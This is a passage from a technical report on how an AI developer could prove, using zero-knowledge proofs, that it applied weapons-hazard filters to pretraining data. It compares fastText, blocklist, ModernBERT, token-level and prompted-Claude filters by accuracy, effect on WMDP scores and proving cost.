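*z*₁ = *b*₁ · (*x*₁ + … + *x*_N) ÷ *N*  and  *z*₂ = *b*₂ · (*x*₁ + … + *x*_N) ÷ *N*.

Softmax gives the probability of hazard text as

*p* = *e*^*z*₁ ÷ (*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)).

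The probability depends only on the difference between the scores and rises with it. If the developer removes documents with *p* ≥ *t*, the filter removes a document exactly when *z*₁ − *z*₂ ≥ *θ*, where *θ* = ln(*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)). Subtracting the second score from the first gives

*z*₁ − *z*₂ = (*s*₁ + … + *s*_N) ÷ *N*,  where *s*ᵢ = (*b*₁ − *b*₂) · *x*ᵢ.

Each *s*ᵢ is a single number that depends on the word or pair and not on the document. The developer can therefore compute it once for every entry in the vocabulary and throw the vectors away. The filter removes a document when

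(*s*₁ − *θ*) + … + (*s*_N − *θ*) ≥ 0.

*Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (Zolotov and Kung, 2017) proves that any fastText classifier with *m* classes is equivalent to one with *m* − 1 numbers per word and no separate layer of weights. The paper leaves out word pairs, but the same algebra applies because each pair is just another entry with its own vector. A two-class filter with 10 million entries and 100 numbers per vector has a billion numbers during training and needs only 10 million afterwards.

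### A six-word example

Suppose a developer removes documents with a hazard probability of 73% or more, which makes *θ* almost exactly 1. The table applies this rule to the sentence "Vets vaccinate cattle against anthrax spores", using invented scores. The third column is 10 × (*s* − 1), which makes every entry a whole number.

| Word or pair | Score *s* | 10 × (*s* − 1) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
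| vets | −2.0 | −30 | −30 |
| vaccinate | −1.0 | −20 | −50 |
| cattle | −1.5 | −25 | −75 |
| against | 0.0 | −10 | −85 |
| anthrax | 6.0 | 50 | −35 |
| spores | 4.5 | 35 | 0 |
| vets vaccinate | −1.0 | −20 | −20 |
| vaccinate cattle | −2.5 | −35 | −55 |
| cattle against | −0.5 | −15 | −70 |
| against anthrax | 1.5 | 5 | −65 |
| anthrax spores | 5.0 | 40 | −25 |

The scores add up to 8.5, an average of 0.77 over the 11 features. This corresponds to a probability of 68%, so the filter keeps the sentence. A blocklist containing "anthrax" and "spores" would have flagged it. FastText can learn that veterinary words make a document less suspicious, which should improve precision.

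Averaging also lets harmless text outweigh hazard text in the same document. Suppose a page has 200 features from a hazardous passage, with an average score of 3, and 1,800 others with an average of −1. The overall average is (600 − 1,800) ÷ 2,000 = −0.6, so the page passes easily. A blocklist would flag the page if the passage contained two listed terms. A developer could reduce the problem by scoring long documents in sections and removing any document with a section over the threshold. This would add only one comparison per section to the proof.

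### What the proof contains

The developer commits to the table of whole-number scores. For each word and pair in a retained document, a lookup argument proves that the score used in the sum matches the one in the table. The proof then adds up the scores. In the example the total is −25, and looking up −1 − (−25) = 24 in the table from 0 to 65,535 proves that the total is below zero. Long documents have larger totals, so they need two or three of these range lookups.

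The proof includes no matrix products. The developer did all the multiplication of vectors by weights when building the score table. The proof doesn't have to cover that step, because the developer claims only that it applied the committed filter, and the score table is the whole filter.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a protocol with the same structure that shows whether a text was probably in a model's training data. The prover looks up a logarithm for each token's probability, adds up the values for the *k* least likely tokens, and uses a table from 0 to 65,535 to compare the sum with a threshold. The sum stays secret. The reported proving time is a few seconds, regardless of the text's length. This is good evidence that the method works, but the time doesn't apply to a filter, which has to add up the scores of every word in every retained document.

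### Word pairs, rounding and splitting text

A vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10 billion possible pairs, too many for each to have its own score. FastText uses a hash function to sort pairs into a fixed number of buckets, and all the pairs in a bucket share a vector. Joulin and colleagues used 10 million buckets for pairs, while *Essential-Web v1.0* used one million for runs of up to four words.

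The proof has to show that each pair went into the right bucket, or the developer could move "anthrax spores" to a bucket with a negative score. A simple hash might multiply the first word's number by 31, add the second word's number and keep the remainder after division by 100. For words 41 and 87, the sum is 1,358, so the pair belongs in bucket 58. The developer supplies the quotient, 13, and the bucket, and the proof checks that 13 × 100 + 58 = 1,358 and that the quotient is small. The bucket needs no separate size check, because the score table has only 100 rows.

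Ordinary hash functions often rely on numbers overflowing at 32 or 64 bits. Field arithmetic wraps around at a different point, so imitating the overflow would take extra committed numbers. A developer that trains its own classifier can avoid this by choosing a simpler hash from the start. Hashing also means the developer never has to prove that a pair is missing from a list, as it would with n-gram matching, because every pair is assigned to a bucket.

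FastText computes with fractions, but the proof needs whole numbers, so each score is rounded to a whole number of thousandths. This shifts each score, and therefore the average, by at most 0.0005, however long the document. Only documents whose average is within 0.0005 of the threshold can get a different result. The developer can filter with the rounded scores from the start, or drop the few retained documents that fail the rounded test.

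*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) points out that fastText adds an invisible end marker to every document and learns a vector for it, as it does for a word. The marker hardly matters on a long page, but it can determine whether the filter removes a short one. If the marker had a score of 4 in the example, the total would be 12.5 over 12 features, the average would be 1.04, and the filter would remove the sentence. If the filter includes the marker, the proof has to include it too.

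Splitting text into words could add more to the proof than any other step. The *Essential-Web* classifiers split text at spaces, so "anthrax" and "anthrax," with a comma are different words. A developer that has committed to language-model tokens would first have to prove how they turn back into characters, then find the spaces and match each word to its entry. This is about as much work as searching for blocklist terms.

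A developer could instead train fastText on the tokens themselves, so that the filter reads the committed data directly. This may also improve accuracy, as it did for mathematics and code in two studies that *Essential-Web v1.0* cites. Hazard text might be harder, because the names of rare organisms and compounds tend to break into several tokens. The token "fil" is weak evidence of a filovirus, so the classifier would rely more on pairs or longer runs of tokens.

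### Anthropic's fastText and named-entity filters

Chen and colleagues built a fastText filter and a named-entity filter for their August 2025 comparison of ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained the fastText filter on words and word pairs from documents labelled harmful or harmless. For the named-entity filter, they listed names that call for extra caution, searched for them by string matching, and scored each document by the density of those names.

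The named-entity filter is also a sum of word scores. Each listed name counts as 1, every other word counts as 0, and *θ* is the highest density allowed. If the limit were 1%, four names would remove a 300-word page but not a 3,000-word one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist would flag both. A proof would need the same search as a blocklist, plus a word count. The post doesn't give the list's length or the density limit.

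The named-entity filter was the cheapest to run. FastText was orders of magnitude cheaper than a small fine-tuned language model. The classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, cost far more than the small one. The post doesn't give the costs in dollars or computing time.

Much less is known about how well the fastText and named-entity filters worked. The post shows fastText's F1 score only in a chart, but it can't be above 0.94, the score of the second-best classifier. Chen and colleagues left the named-entity filter out of this comparison because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful text. They also didn't train a model on data filtered by either method alone. Combining the named-entity filter with the fine-tuned language model brought no consistent improvement.

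Nobody seems to have published the recall of fastText, or of any other classifier that adds up word scores, on chemical, biological or nuclear text. *DETER* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.78 for a logistic regression on medical text, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports 0.94 for a linear classifier on medical documents. But both classifiers take their input from a neural network that has already read the text, so a proof would have to cover the network too.

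Filling this gap would take little work. FastText trains in minutes on one processor, and the labelled papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their blocklist would be enough for a first comparison. On those papers, fastText would probably have better precision than the blocklist's 58%, because it can treat general biology vocabulary as evidence that a document isn't hazardous. Its recall on forum posts or text in other languages would depend on whether the training examples included such text.

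### The proving cost next to a blocklist's

A learned linear filter need not take much longer to prove than a blocklist, and it could take less time. Each time in the table is the number of values a developer would have to commit to per token, multiplied by the same 1.7 microseconds. These times are rough estimates, because nobody has built a proof for a fastText hazard filter. They leave out most of the lookup argument for every filter, so the comparison between filters is more reliable than the times themselves.

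| Filter | Committed numbers per token | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram matching | 7 | 12 µs |
| FastText on tokens and token pairs | 5 | 9 µs |
| Blocklist | 12 | 20 µs |
| FastText on words split at spaces | about 15 | about 26 µs |

For fastText on tokens, the five numbers are the token, its score, the pair's bucket, the quotient from the hash and the pair's score. The blocklist's 12 come from its three numbers per character. The named-entity filter would take about as long to prove as a blocklist. N-gram matching is likely to be somewhat slower than the table suggests, because it needs about seven lookups per token, compared with three for fastText, and one of the seven is in a table of 200 million rows.

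Training fastText on more examples or with longer vectors would not change the proving time, because the proof uses only the finished scores. Using longer runs of tokens would increase it, because each extra run length adds about three numbers per token. A classifier that used runs of up to four tokens would need about 11 numbers and 19 microseconds, nearly the same as the blocklist.

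## Small neural classifiers: ModernBERT behind a blocklist, and token-level filters

FastText gives a word the same score in every document, apart from what it learns about adjacent pairs. But Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" can be a term from virology or from computer security. Often only the rest of the text shows which. A neural classifier computes a representation of each word that depends on the words around it, which should make it a more accurate filter. This also makes the proof much longer, because the developer can no longer work out each word's score in advance.

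### ModernBERT as a second stage

O'Brien and colleagues ran ModernBERT-Large, a neural classifier with 395 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on the documents their blocklist flagged. ModernBERT is an encoder, which means that it processes a whole passage at once and uses the text on both sides of every token, whereas the models behind chatbots read from left to right and predict the next token. Two older encoders, BERT and SciBERT, did worse in early tests, probably because ModernBERT can take in 8,192 tokens at a time.

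They trained it for one pass over 198,184 labelled documents:

| Source | Hazard documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and related collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites as lectures, exams and articles | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Flagged web pages, labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The harmless papers include some on cybersecurity, economics, physics and law. Only the web pages resemble the text the classifier is used on, and their labels came from Llama, so the classifier will have learned Llama's mistakes too.

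The filter splits documents longer than the 8,192-token window into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This reduces the dilution that weakens fastText's average, although the filter can still miss a hazardous passage within a chunk.

O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of their annealing data. Annealing is a final training phase with extra scientific and instructional text, and theirs used 50 billion tokens. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would make sense for someone who thought missing a hazard document was about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

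They also tried a threshold of 0.5, which removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The blocklist had flagged 8.42% of them, so the classifier removed about 11.2% of the flagged documents. Llama had labeled 11.4% of its sample of flagged documents as hazardous, so the classifier seems to remove about as many documents as Llama would have, though not necessarily the same ones.

Building and running the pipeline took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the number needed to train the language model. Rewriting papers to make training examples accounted for half of these, while running the classifier over the flagged documents took only about 0.25%. The filtering run took a larger share of time, occupying 80 graphics processors for a day and a half. That is 2,880 processor-hours, or 18% of the time that training took, though the processors may have been idle during the blocklist search.

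### What the classifier added

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with each combination of the two filters in the two phases. They call the blocklist alone the "strong" filter, because it removes more, and the two-stage version the "weak" filter. (In the main part of the paper, "weak" refers to a model with the blocklist alone in pretraining and both stages only in annealing.)

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP, choices shown | WMDP, choices hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
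|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Two stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| Two stages | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

The first WMDP column covers the 868 questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept. In the second column, the model is never shown the choices together, and its answer is the choice it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

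Averaged over the two WMDP tests, the model trained without a filter scored 39.66%, the one with the blocklist alone 29.90%, and the one with two-stage filtering throughout 30.50%. Both filters clearly worked. The 0.6-point gap between them is too small to rank them, because each WMDP score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the number of questions alone and comes from a single training run. O'Brien and colleagues also report 34.68% elsewhere for what appears to be the same blocklist model on the same 868 questions, 0.7 points below the figure in the table.

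The blocklist alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and two stages lowered it by 1.0. The advantage of two stages is larger on the four-test average, but much of that comes from LAMBADA, which asks models to predict the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores are unsteady, and a little extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered model's score by nearly 10 points. The blocklist mostly removes harmless biology, which none of these tests measures well. O'Brien and colleagues count only four of MMLU's 57 subjects as overlapping with the text they filtered.

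The classifier can improve precision but cannot add recall. It runs only on documents that the blocklist flags, so the combined recall is the blocklist's recall multiplied by the share of flagged hazard documents that the classifier removes. If the blocklist has 98% recall and the classifier removes 95% of the hazard documents it receives, the combined recall is 93%. Lowering the classifier's threshold can raise this towards 98% but not above it. If the blocklist's recall on the real web is only 91%, the combined recall cannot exceed 91%.

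The description of the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* gives no precision or recall, so the 95% is only an illustration. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier kept about 30.7 million pretraining documents that the blocklist alone would have removed. By Llama's estimate, most of them were harmless.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document that is hazardous in one paragraph may be useful in the rest. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous capabilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. One method left medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The other also replaced each of those tokens with a marker for hidden text.

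Their corpus of educational web pages shows why this could help. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document-level classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical by their token labels. Removing those documents would discard about as much harmless text as medical text and leave scattered medical tokens in the rest.

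Token labels are hard to obtain, since no expert can mark millions of words one by one. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting language models. It breaks down the numbers inside a model into thousands of features, of which only a few are active on any one token and many correspond to a recognisable subject. The labelling went as follows:

1. They took an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, with about 16,000 features.
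2. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. After they discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, 600 remained.
3. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above their average).
4. They then marked the neighbours of medical tokens if at least one medical feature was active on them at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.

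The last step lets the method mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample of 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, then trained a much smaller classifier on the sample. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The classifier consists of a small language model that turns each token into a vector and a linear probe, a single set of weights that turns the vector into a score. They trained only the probe on the labels.

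| Model under the probe | F1, mostly academic papers | F1, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Older type of encoder, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two models reading in opposite directions, 61 million each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the pretraining text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The same, 113 million each | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| The same, 224 million each | 0.856 | 0.894 |

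Rathi and Radford pretrained all of these except ModernBERT themselves, on text similar to what the classifier would read. A pair of 61-million-parameter models beat ModernBERT by about 0.07 on web pages. This comparison doesn't show how good the Deep Ignorance filter is, because O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned all of ModernBERT's parameters, while Rathi and Radford left them unchanged.

Proving that the small pair ran would also be much easier. In each 61-million-parameter model, about 45 million parameters belong to the vocabulary table, which holds 448 numbers for each of roughly 100,000 tokens and is read by lookup, without multiplication. That leaves about 17 million parameters per model that are used in multiplications, or 34 million for the pair, compared with more than 300 million in ModernBERT-Large.

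### How much does the classifier's accuracy matter?

Rathi and Radford tested how classifier errors affect filtering by randomly flipping some of the verdicts of their best classifier, which already disagreed with the token labels 11% of the time. Flipping 10% of the verdicts, for instance, raises the error rate to about 19%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high.

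More accurate classifiers were also better filters when no artificial errors were added. Rathi and Radford set every classifier in the table to remove exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate classifiers produced models that were worse at medicine at the same level of ability in other subjects.

A developer can partly make up for a weak classifier by lowering the threshold, which removes more tokens, including more harmless text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, this improved the balance between losing medicine and keeping other subjects, as long as the models were large enough to learn the other subjects from the remaining text. They conclude that even bad classifiers can be effective filters given enough pretraining compute. Their evidence is indirect, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier, not a bad one. Aggressive filtering also made the models worse in all areas.

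These results suggest that a classifier's accuracy mostly determines how much useful text a developer must discard to reach a given recall. The threshold does not affect the work of proving that a document passed, so a small classifier with a low threshold could match the recall of a large one and take less time to prove, while discarding more harmless text.

Randomly flipped verdicts let through scattered tokens from every topic, but a real hazard filter may miss whole kinds of text that its training examples left out. Lowering the threshold may not help if the filter scores such text close to zero.

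Training labels also don't need to be precise. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. A large token classifier trained on labels from a much weaker one outperformed the weaker model, but large document classifiers trained the same way did worse than the models that labeled their data. This is encouraging for weapons text, where expert labels are scarce and mostly cover whole papers.

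The effect of filtering also grew with the size of the language model. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for document filtering. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. If so, recall would matter more for the biggest developers than these experiments suggest.

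Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective. A developer therefore cannot avoid much of the work of proving the filter ran by filtering only the last part of the corpus.

A token filter needs a different claim from the one for whole documents. If the developer replaces medical or hazardous tokens with a marker, the committed corpus holds the edited text, but the classifier read the original. The developer could commit to the originals too and prove that the editing was correct. Or it could rerun the classifier on the edited text and prove that every remaining token scores below the threshold. The second option is simpler, although some tokens would need another round of editing because their scores depend on their neighbours. If the developer instead leaves the tokens in the corpus and ignores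 them in training, it must prove something about the training as well as the corpus.

### Why context takes so long to prove

Provers for small models are mostly tested on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters in 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. ModernBERT has the same kinds of step. Both steps consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which sumcheck can prove fairly efficiently because they are sums of products. The operations between the multiplications are harder to express as equations.

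In attention, the model computes a score for every pair of tokens and uses softmax to turn a token's scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a token has the scores 2, 1 and 0 with three other tokens. Softmax raises *e* to each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each by their sum, 11.11. The weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

A proof does this in whole numbers. The developer looks up the three exponentials in a table, as 739, 272 and 100, and the proof adds them to get 1,111. To find the first weight in thousandths, the developer divides 739,000 by 1,111 and supplies the quotient, 665, and the remainder, 185. The proof checks that 665 × 1,111 + 185 = 739,000 and uses another lookup to check that the remainder is less than 1,111. Each attention weight therefore needs about three committed numbers and at least two lookups.

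GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head has its own set of attention weights. In an encoder of the same shape, a token in a 1,000-token document would have 12 × 12 × 1,000 = 144,000 attention weights, whereas the fastText filter needed three lookups per token.

Other steps add to this. GPT-2's feed-forward step applies a curve called GELU to 3,072 numbers in each of its 12 layers, which makes about 37,000 lookups per token. Normalisation keeps the vectors to a steady size by dividing each one by a measure of its length. The proof can add up the squares directly but needs a table for the square root. Each multiplication also produces a number with more digits, which the prover must round, and a lookup then shows that the rounding was correct.

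*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) replaces the exact exponentials, GELU and square roots with tables of 65,536 rows. This raised the language models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, by less than 0.01%. Simple polynomials would avoid the tables, but the ones Wang tried roughly doubled the perplexity.

The classifier's last step needs no softmax. As with fastText, the filter can compare the difference between the two class scores with a fixed number, which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about −4.55 for a threshold of 0.0105. The softmaxes inside the layers have to stay because later steps use their results.

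Adjusting a classifier to suit a prover can change its decisions. In *Jolt Atlas*, Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) keep some tables small by dividing the inputs to certain functions by four, without correcting for this later. They report that this changes the output by up to 55 units on a scale of 128, which they consider acceptable for most purposes. A filter that removes anything scoring above about 1% could be more sensitive to such changes. As with rounded fastText scores, the developer could filter with the altered classifier from the start, but would have to measure its recall again.

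### Measured proving times for small models

The first four rows below come from a survey of reported prover costs by Xia and colleagues, who warn that the costs are not directly comparable because the provers differ in hardware, security level and number format.

| Prover | Model | Input | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Whole generated sequences | Server and desktop processors | 0.34–0.47 s per token |
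| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Whole generated sequences | Server and desktop processors | 0.69–0.94 s per token |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 tokens | Server processor | 0.30 s per token |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Probably 32 tokens | Server processor | 21.8 s, or 0.68 s per token |
| Jolt Atlas | GPT-2 | No length given | Laptop (Apple M3, 16 GB) | About 38 s |
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT, 0.25 million | No length given | Laptop (Apple M3, 16 GB) | 14 s |
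| NanoZK | One layer, vectors of 128 numbers | No length given | Server processor, 64 GB | 94.2 s |

Xia and colleagues inferred zkGPT's 32 tokens from the size of its matrices. The Jolt Atlas times come from its developers and lack an input length, so they cannot be converted to a time per token. The field has moved quickly. Wang reports that an earlier system, ZKML, took 67 minutes for GPT-2 on a processor with as many threads as zkGPT's.

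In Wang's measurements, attention took most of the proving time at larger vector widths. On one server processor, proving attention alone took 0.9 seconds at width 16 (vectors of 16 numbers), 92.9 seconds at width 128 and 184.3 seconds at width 256. The feed-forward step took about 6.3 seconds at any width up to 768. Proving a whole layer at width 256 needed more than the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory. For GPT-2's full width, Wang projects, but did not measure, about 68 seconds per layer on a graphics processor, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence.

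Attention does not dominate every proof. NanoZK proves matrix products inefficiently, by writing out their multiplications as equations. Jolt Atlas uses sumcheck for them and spends about 16 of its 38 seconds on this step. It spends about 13 seconds committing to data and opening the commitments, and most of the rest computing the witness. Xia and colleagues' measurements also show that no single step dominates across systems.

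Shrinking the model may also save less proving time than expected. GPT-2 is 500 times the size of nanoGPT, yet Jolt Atlas took less than three times as long to prove it. The inputs may have differed in length, but some of the work clearly doesn't shrink with the model. In proofs of fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues found that opening the commitment to the model's fixed weights took nearly the same time for inputs of 64 and 2,048 tokens. A hazard filter runs the same classifier on millions of documents, so a developer could prove many runs together and spread this work among them.

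All of these models are decoders, which read from left to right, but encoders such as ModernBERT use the same operations. Benno and colleagues intend Jolt Atlas for classifiers as well, although their benchmarks cover only GPT-2 and nanoGPT. ModernBERT-Large has about 3.2 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so if proving time grows in proportion, it would take one to two seconds per token on a server processor. A 1,000-token document would need more attention weights per token than zkGPT's short input, which would raise the time per token, but sharing work across tokens would lower it. Graphics processors could greatly reduce the time, since they have been used to prove models a hundred times as large as GPT-2 in a similar time per token.

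### Which documents need a classifier proof

A two-stage filter keeps a document if it contains fewer than two listed terms or if the classifier scores every chunk of it below the threshold. Either condition is enough, so the developer has to prove only one of them for each retained document. At a threshold of 0.5, O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining documents divide like this:

| Document | Number | What the developer proves |
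|---|---|---|
| Contains fewer than two listed terms | 375.4 million | The blocklist search |
| Flagged, then kept | 30.7 million | The classifier's score for every chunk |
| Flagged, then removed | 3.9 million | Nothing |

The developer could also use the classifier proof for a clean document, but that would only take longer.

The documents in the middle row would take nearly all the proving time. They are 7.5% of the corpus but probably a larger share of its tokens, because longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms. At the corpus average of about 1,220 tokens each, they would hold 37 billion tokens. The amount of computation reported for running the classifier suggests a higher total. If ModernBERT needed two operations per parameter for each token, it read about 88 billion pretraining tokens, about 78 billion of them in documents it kept.

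At one to two seconds per token, proving these documents would take one server between 1,000 and 5,000 years. At the 20 microseconds per token estimated for a blocklist, searching the clean documents for listed terms would take the same server about three months. Both figures are rough, but errors in them are unlikely to close a gap of several thousandfold.

Lowering the threshold reduces this work because the classifier keeps fewer documents. At 0.0105, it kept 47% of the flagged annealing documents. If the same share held in pretraining, about 16 million documents would need a classifier proof instead of 30.7 million. At a threshold of zero, the filter is just the blocklist, and no document needs a classifier proof. A stricter two-stage filter therefore takes less time to prove, but it removes more of the harmless documents that the blocklist flagged.

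DeepProve's proofs also take 1 to 3.7 seconds each to verify, so checking a separate proof for each of 30.7 million documents would take one verifier a year or more. The developer would need to cover many documents with each proof. The verifier would probably still learn roughly how many documents needed the classifier, unless the developer added dummy documents to hide the number.

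## Language models as classifiers: Anthropic's fine-tuned and prompted filters

ModernBERT learned from labelled examples which biology is dangerous. A model like Claude has already been trained on a great deal of biology, and a developer can tell it in plain English what to look for. In their August 2025 study, Chen and colleagues built three kinds of filter from language models, alongside the fastText and named-entity filters, and then trained new models on filtered data to measure the effect.

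### Fine-tuning, prompting and holdout loss

Chen and colleagues built the fine-tuned classifier by further training a small language model on documents labelled harmful or harmless. They don't give the model's size, saying only that it is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

For the prompted classifier, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content counts as harmful, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag text that broke the rules. Anthropic also tried a second constitution that focused on a different aspect of the subject.

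Holdout loss compares how well two models predict a document. One is an ordinary base model, and the other is a "canary" specialised in harmful text, which should predict such text better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a passage. It equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each token.

Suppose the base model gives the four tokens of a short passage the probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.2. Their product is 0.00002, so the base model's perplexity is the fourth root of 1 ÷ 0.00002, or about 15. The canary gives the same tokens 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.5, with a product of 0.01 and a perplexity of about 3.2. The canary's perplexity is much lower, so the filter marks the passage as harmful. The canary alone would not work, because any model has a low perplexity on harmless text like a cookie notice.

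Chen and colleagues made the canary either by fine-tuning a base model on harmful documents or by putting harmful documents into the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. All the holdout-loss and prompted filters used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The three designs would also differ in what a proof has to cover. The fine-tuned classifier processes each document once. Holdout loss requires two models to process it, which roughly doubles the work. A prompted classifier processes its instructions as well as the document. If the instructions come first, the computation on them is the same for every document, so in principle the developer could prove it once. But every token of the document attends to the instructions. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and a document of 1,220 tokens, each document token would have, on average, about four times as many attention weights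 as without them.

### F1 scores on synthetic documents

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested both classifiers on synthetic ones. The prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a helpful-only version wrote the harmful ones from WMDP questions.

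The gap between the prompted and fine-tuned classifiers is small. If the test set had 1,000 harmful documents and each classifier made as many false alarms as misses, the prompted one would miss 40 and the fine-tuned one 60. The post doesn't give the size of the test set or separate figures for recall and precision.

The test also looks easier than the real task. The same model wrote every document as an answer to an exam question, so each one keeps to a single subject. On the web, a hazardous passage may be in the middle of a long thesis or a badly scanned manual. The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage because it was judging text written by a closely related model.

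Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus. The post doesn't give the cost, but as a rough rule, running a model on a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. Scanning a corpus with a classifier as large as the model being trained therefore adds about a third to the computation needed for training. Chen and colleagues trained models of "medium" size, so Sonnet could well have added more.

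Anthropic ran the small fine-tuned classifier on every document and used Sonnet only as a second step, apparently to check the documents the classifier had flagged.

### What happened in pretraining

To test a filter, Chen and colleagues trained two models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have scored lower because it had less training data.

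Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction reported in the post. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge, chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores were noisy, and filtering raised them at some thresholds and lowered them at others.

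The reduction is a third of a small quantity. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points, and if these margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%. The unfiltered model also had little relevant knowledge to begin with, so the result is weaker evidence about much larger models.

The 33% figure applies to a threshold of 0.939, and the post also shows the trade-offs at other thresholds. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would suit someone who thought losing a harmless document was about 15 times as bad as keeping a harmful one. O'Brien and colleagues' main threshold implied the opposite preference, with keeping a harmful document 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. The scores of a fine-tuned classifier are often poor probabilities, so neither ratio should be taken literally. Still, a high threshold probably lets a good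 deal of hazard text through.

With Sonnet as a second step, this reduction disappeared, and the WMDP score was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's, though the difference may be noise.

### Why the higher F1 score did not help

Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn the definition from labelled data.

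The choice of WMDP may have contributed. Its questions cover knowledge related to weapons rather than instructions for making them, so Sonnet, which was following rules about weapons, may have cleared papers that teach the answers. The filter could then have removed dangerous text without affecting the WMDP score. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet did flag the synthetic answers to the same questions. But a fact about a pathogen looks more suspicious as the answer to a pointed question than inside a long paper.

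F1 can still be useful when the test text resembles the corpus. It did for Rathi and Radford's token classifiers, and higher scores corresponded to better filters. Chen and colleagues' test text did not resemble the corpus, and a difference of 0.02 in F1 did not predict which filter would work.

F1 also counts every document equally. A review article that explains how a toxin works may teach a model more than a hundred pages that mention the toxin in passing, but missing it lowers F1 no more than missing one of those pages. Training a model on the filtered data accounts for this difference but requires a training run for each filter.

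Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged text and found that the samples matched the harmful content they wanted to remove. This is evidence of the filter's precision but not its recall, since they sampled only flagged documents. A regulator who had chosen between the two designs by F1 would have required the one whose use is far harder to prove and which, in this experiment, did not reduce the model's weapons knowledge.

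### How long zkLLM takes

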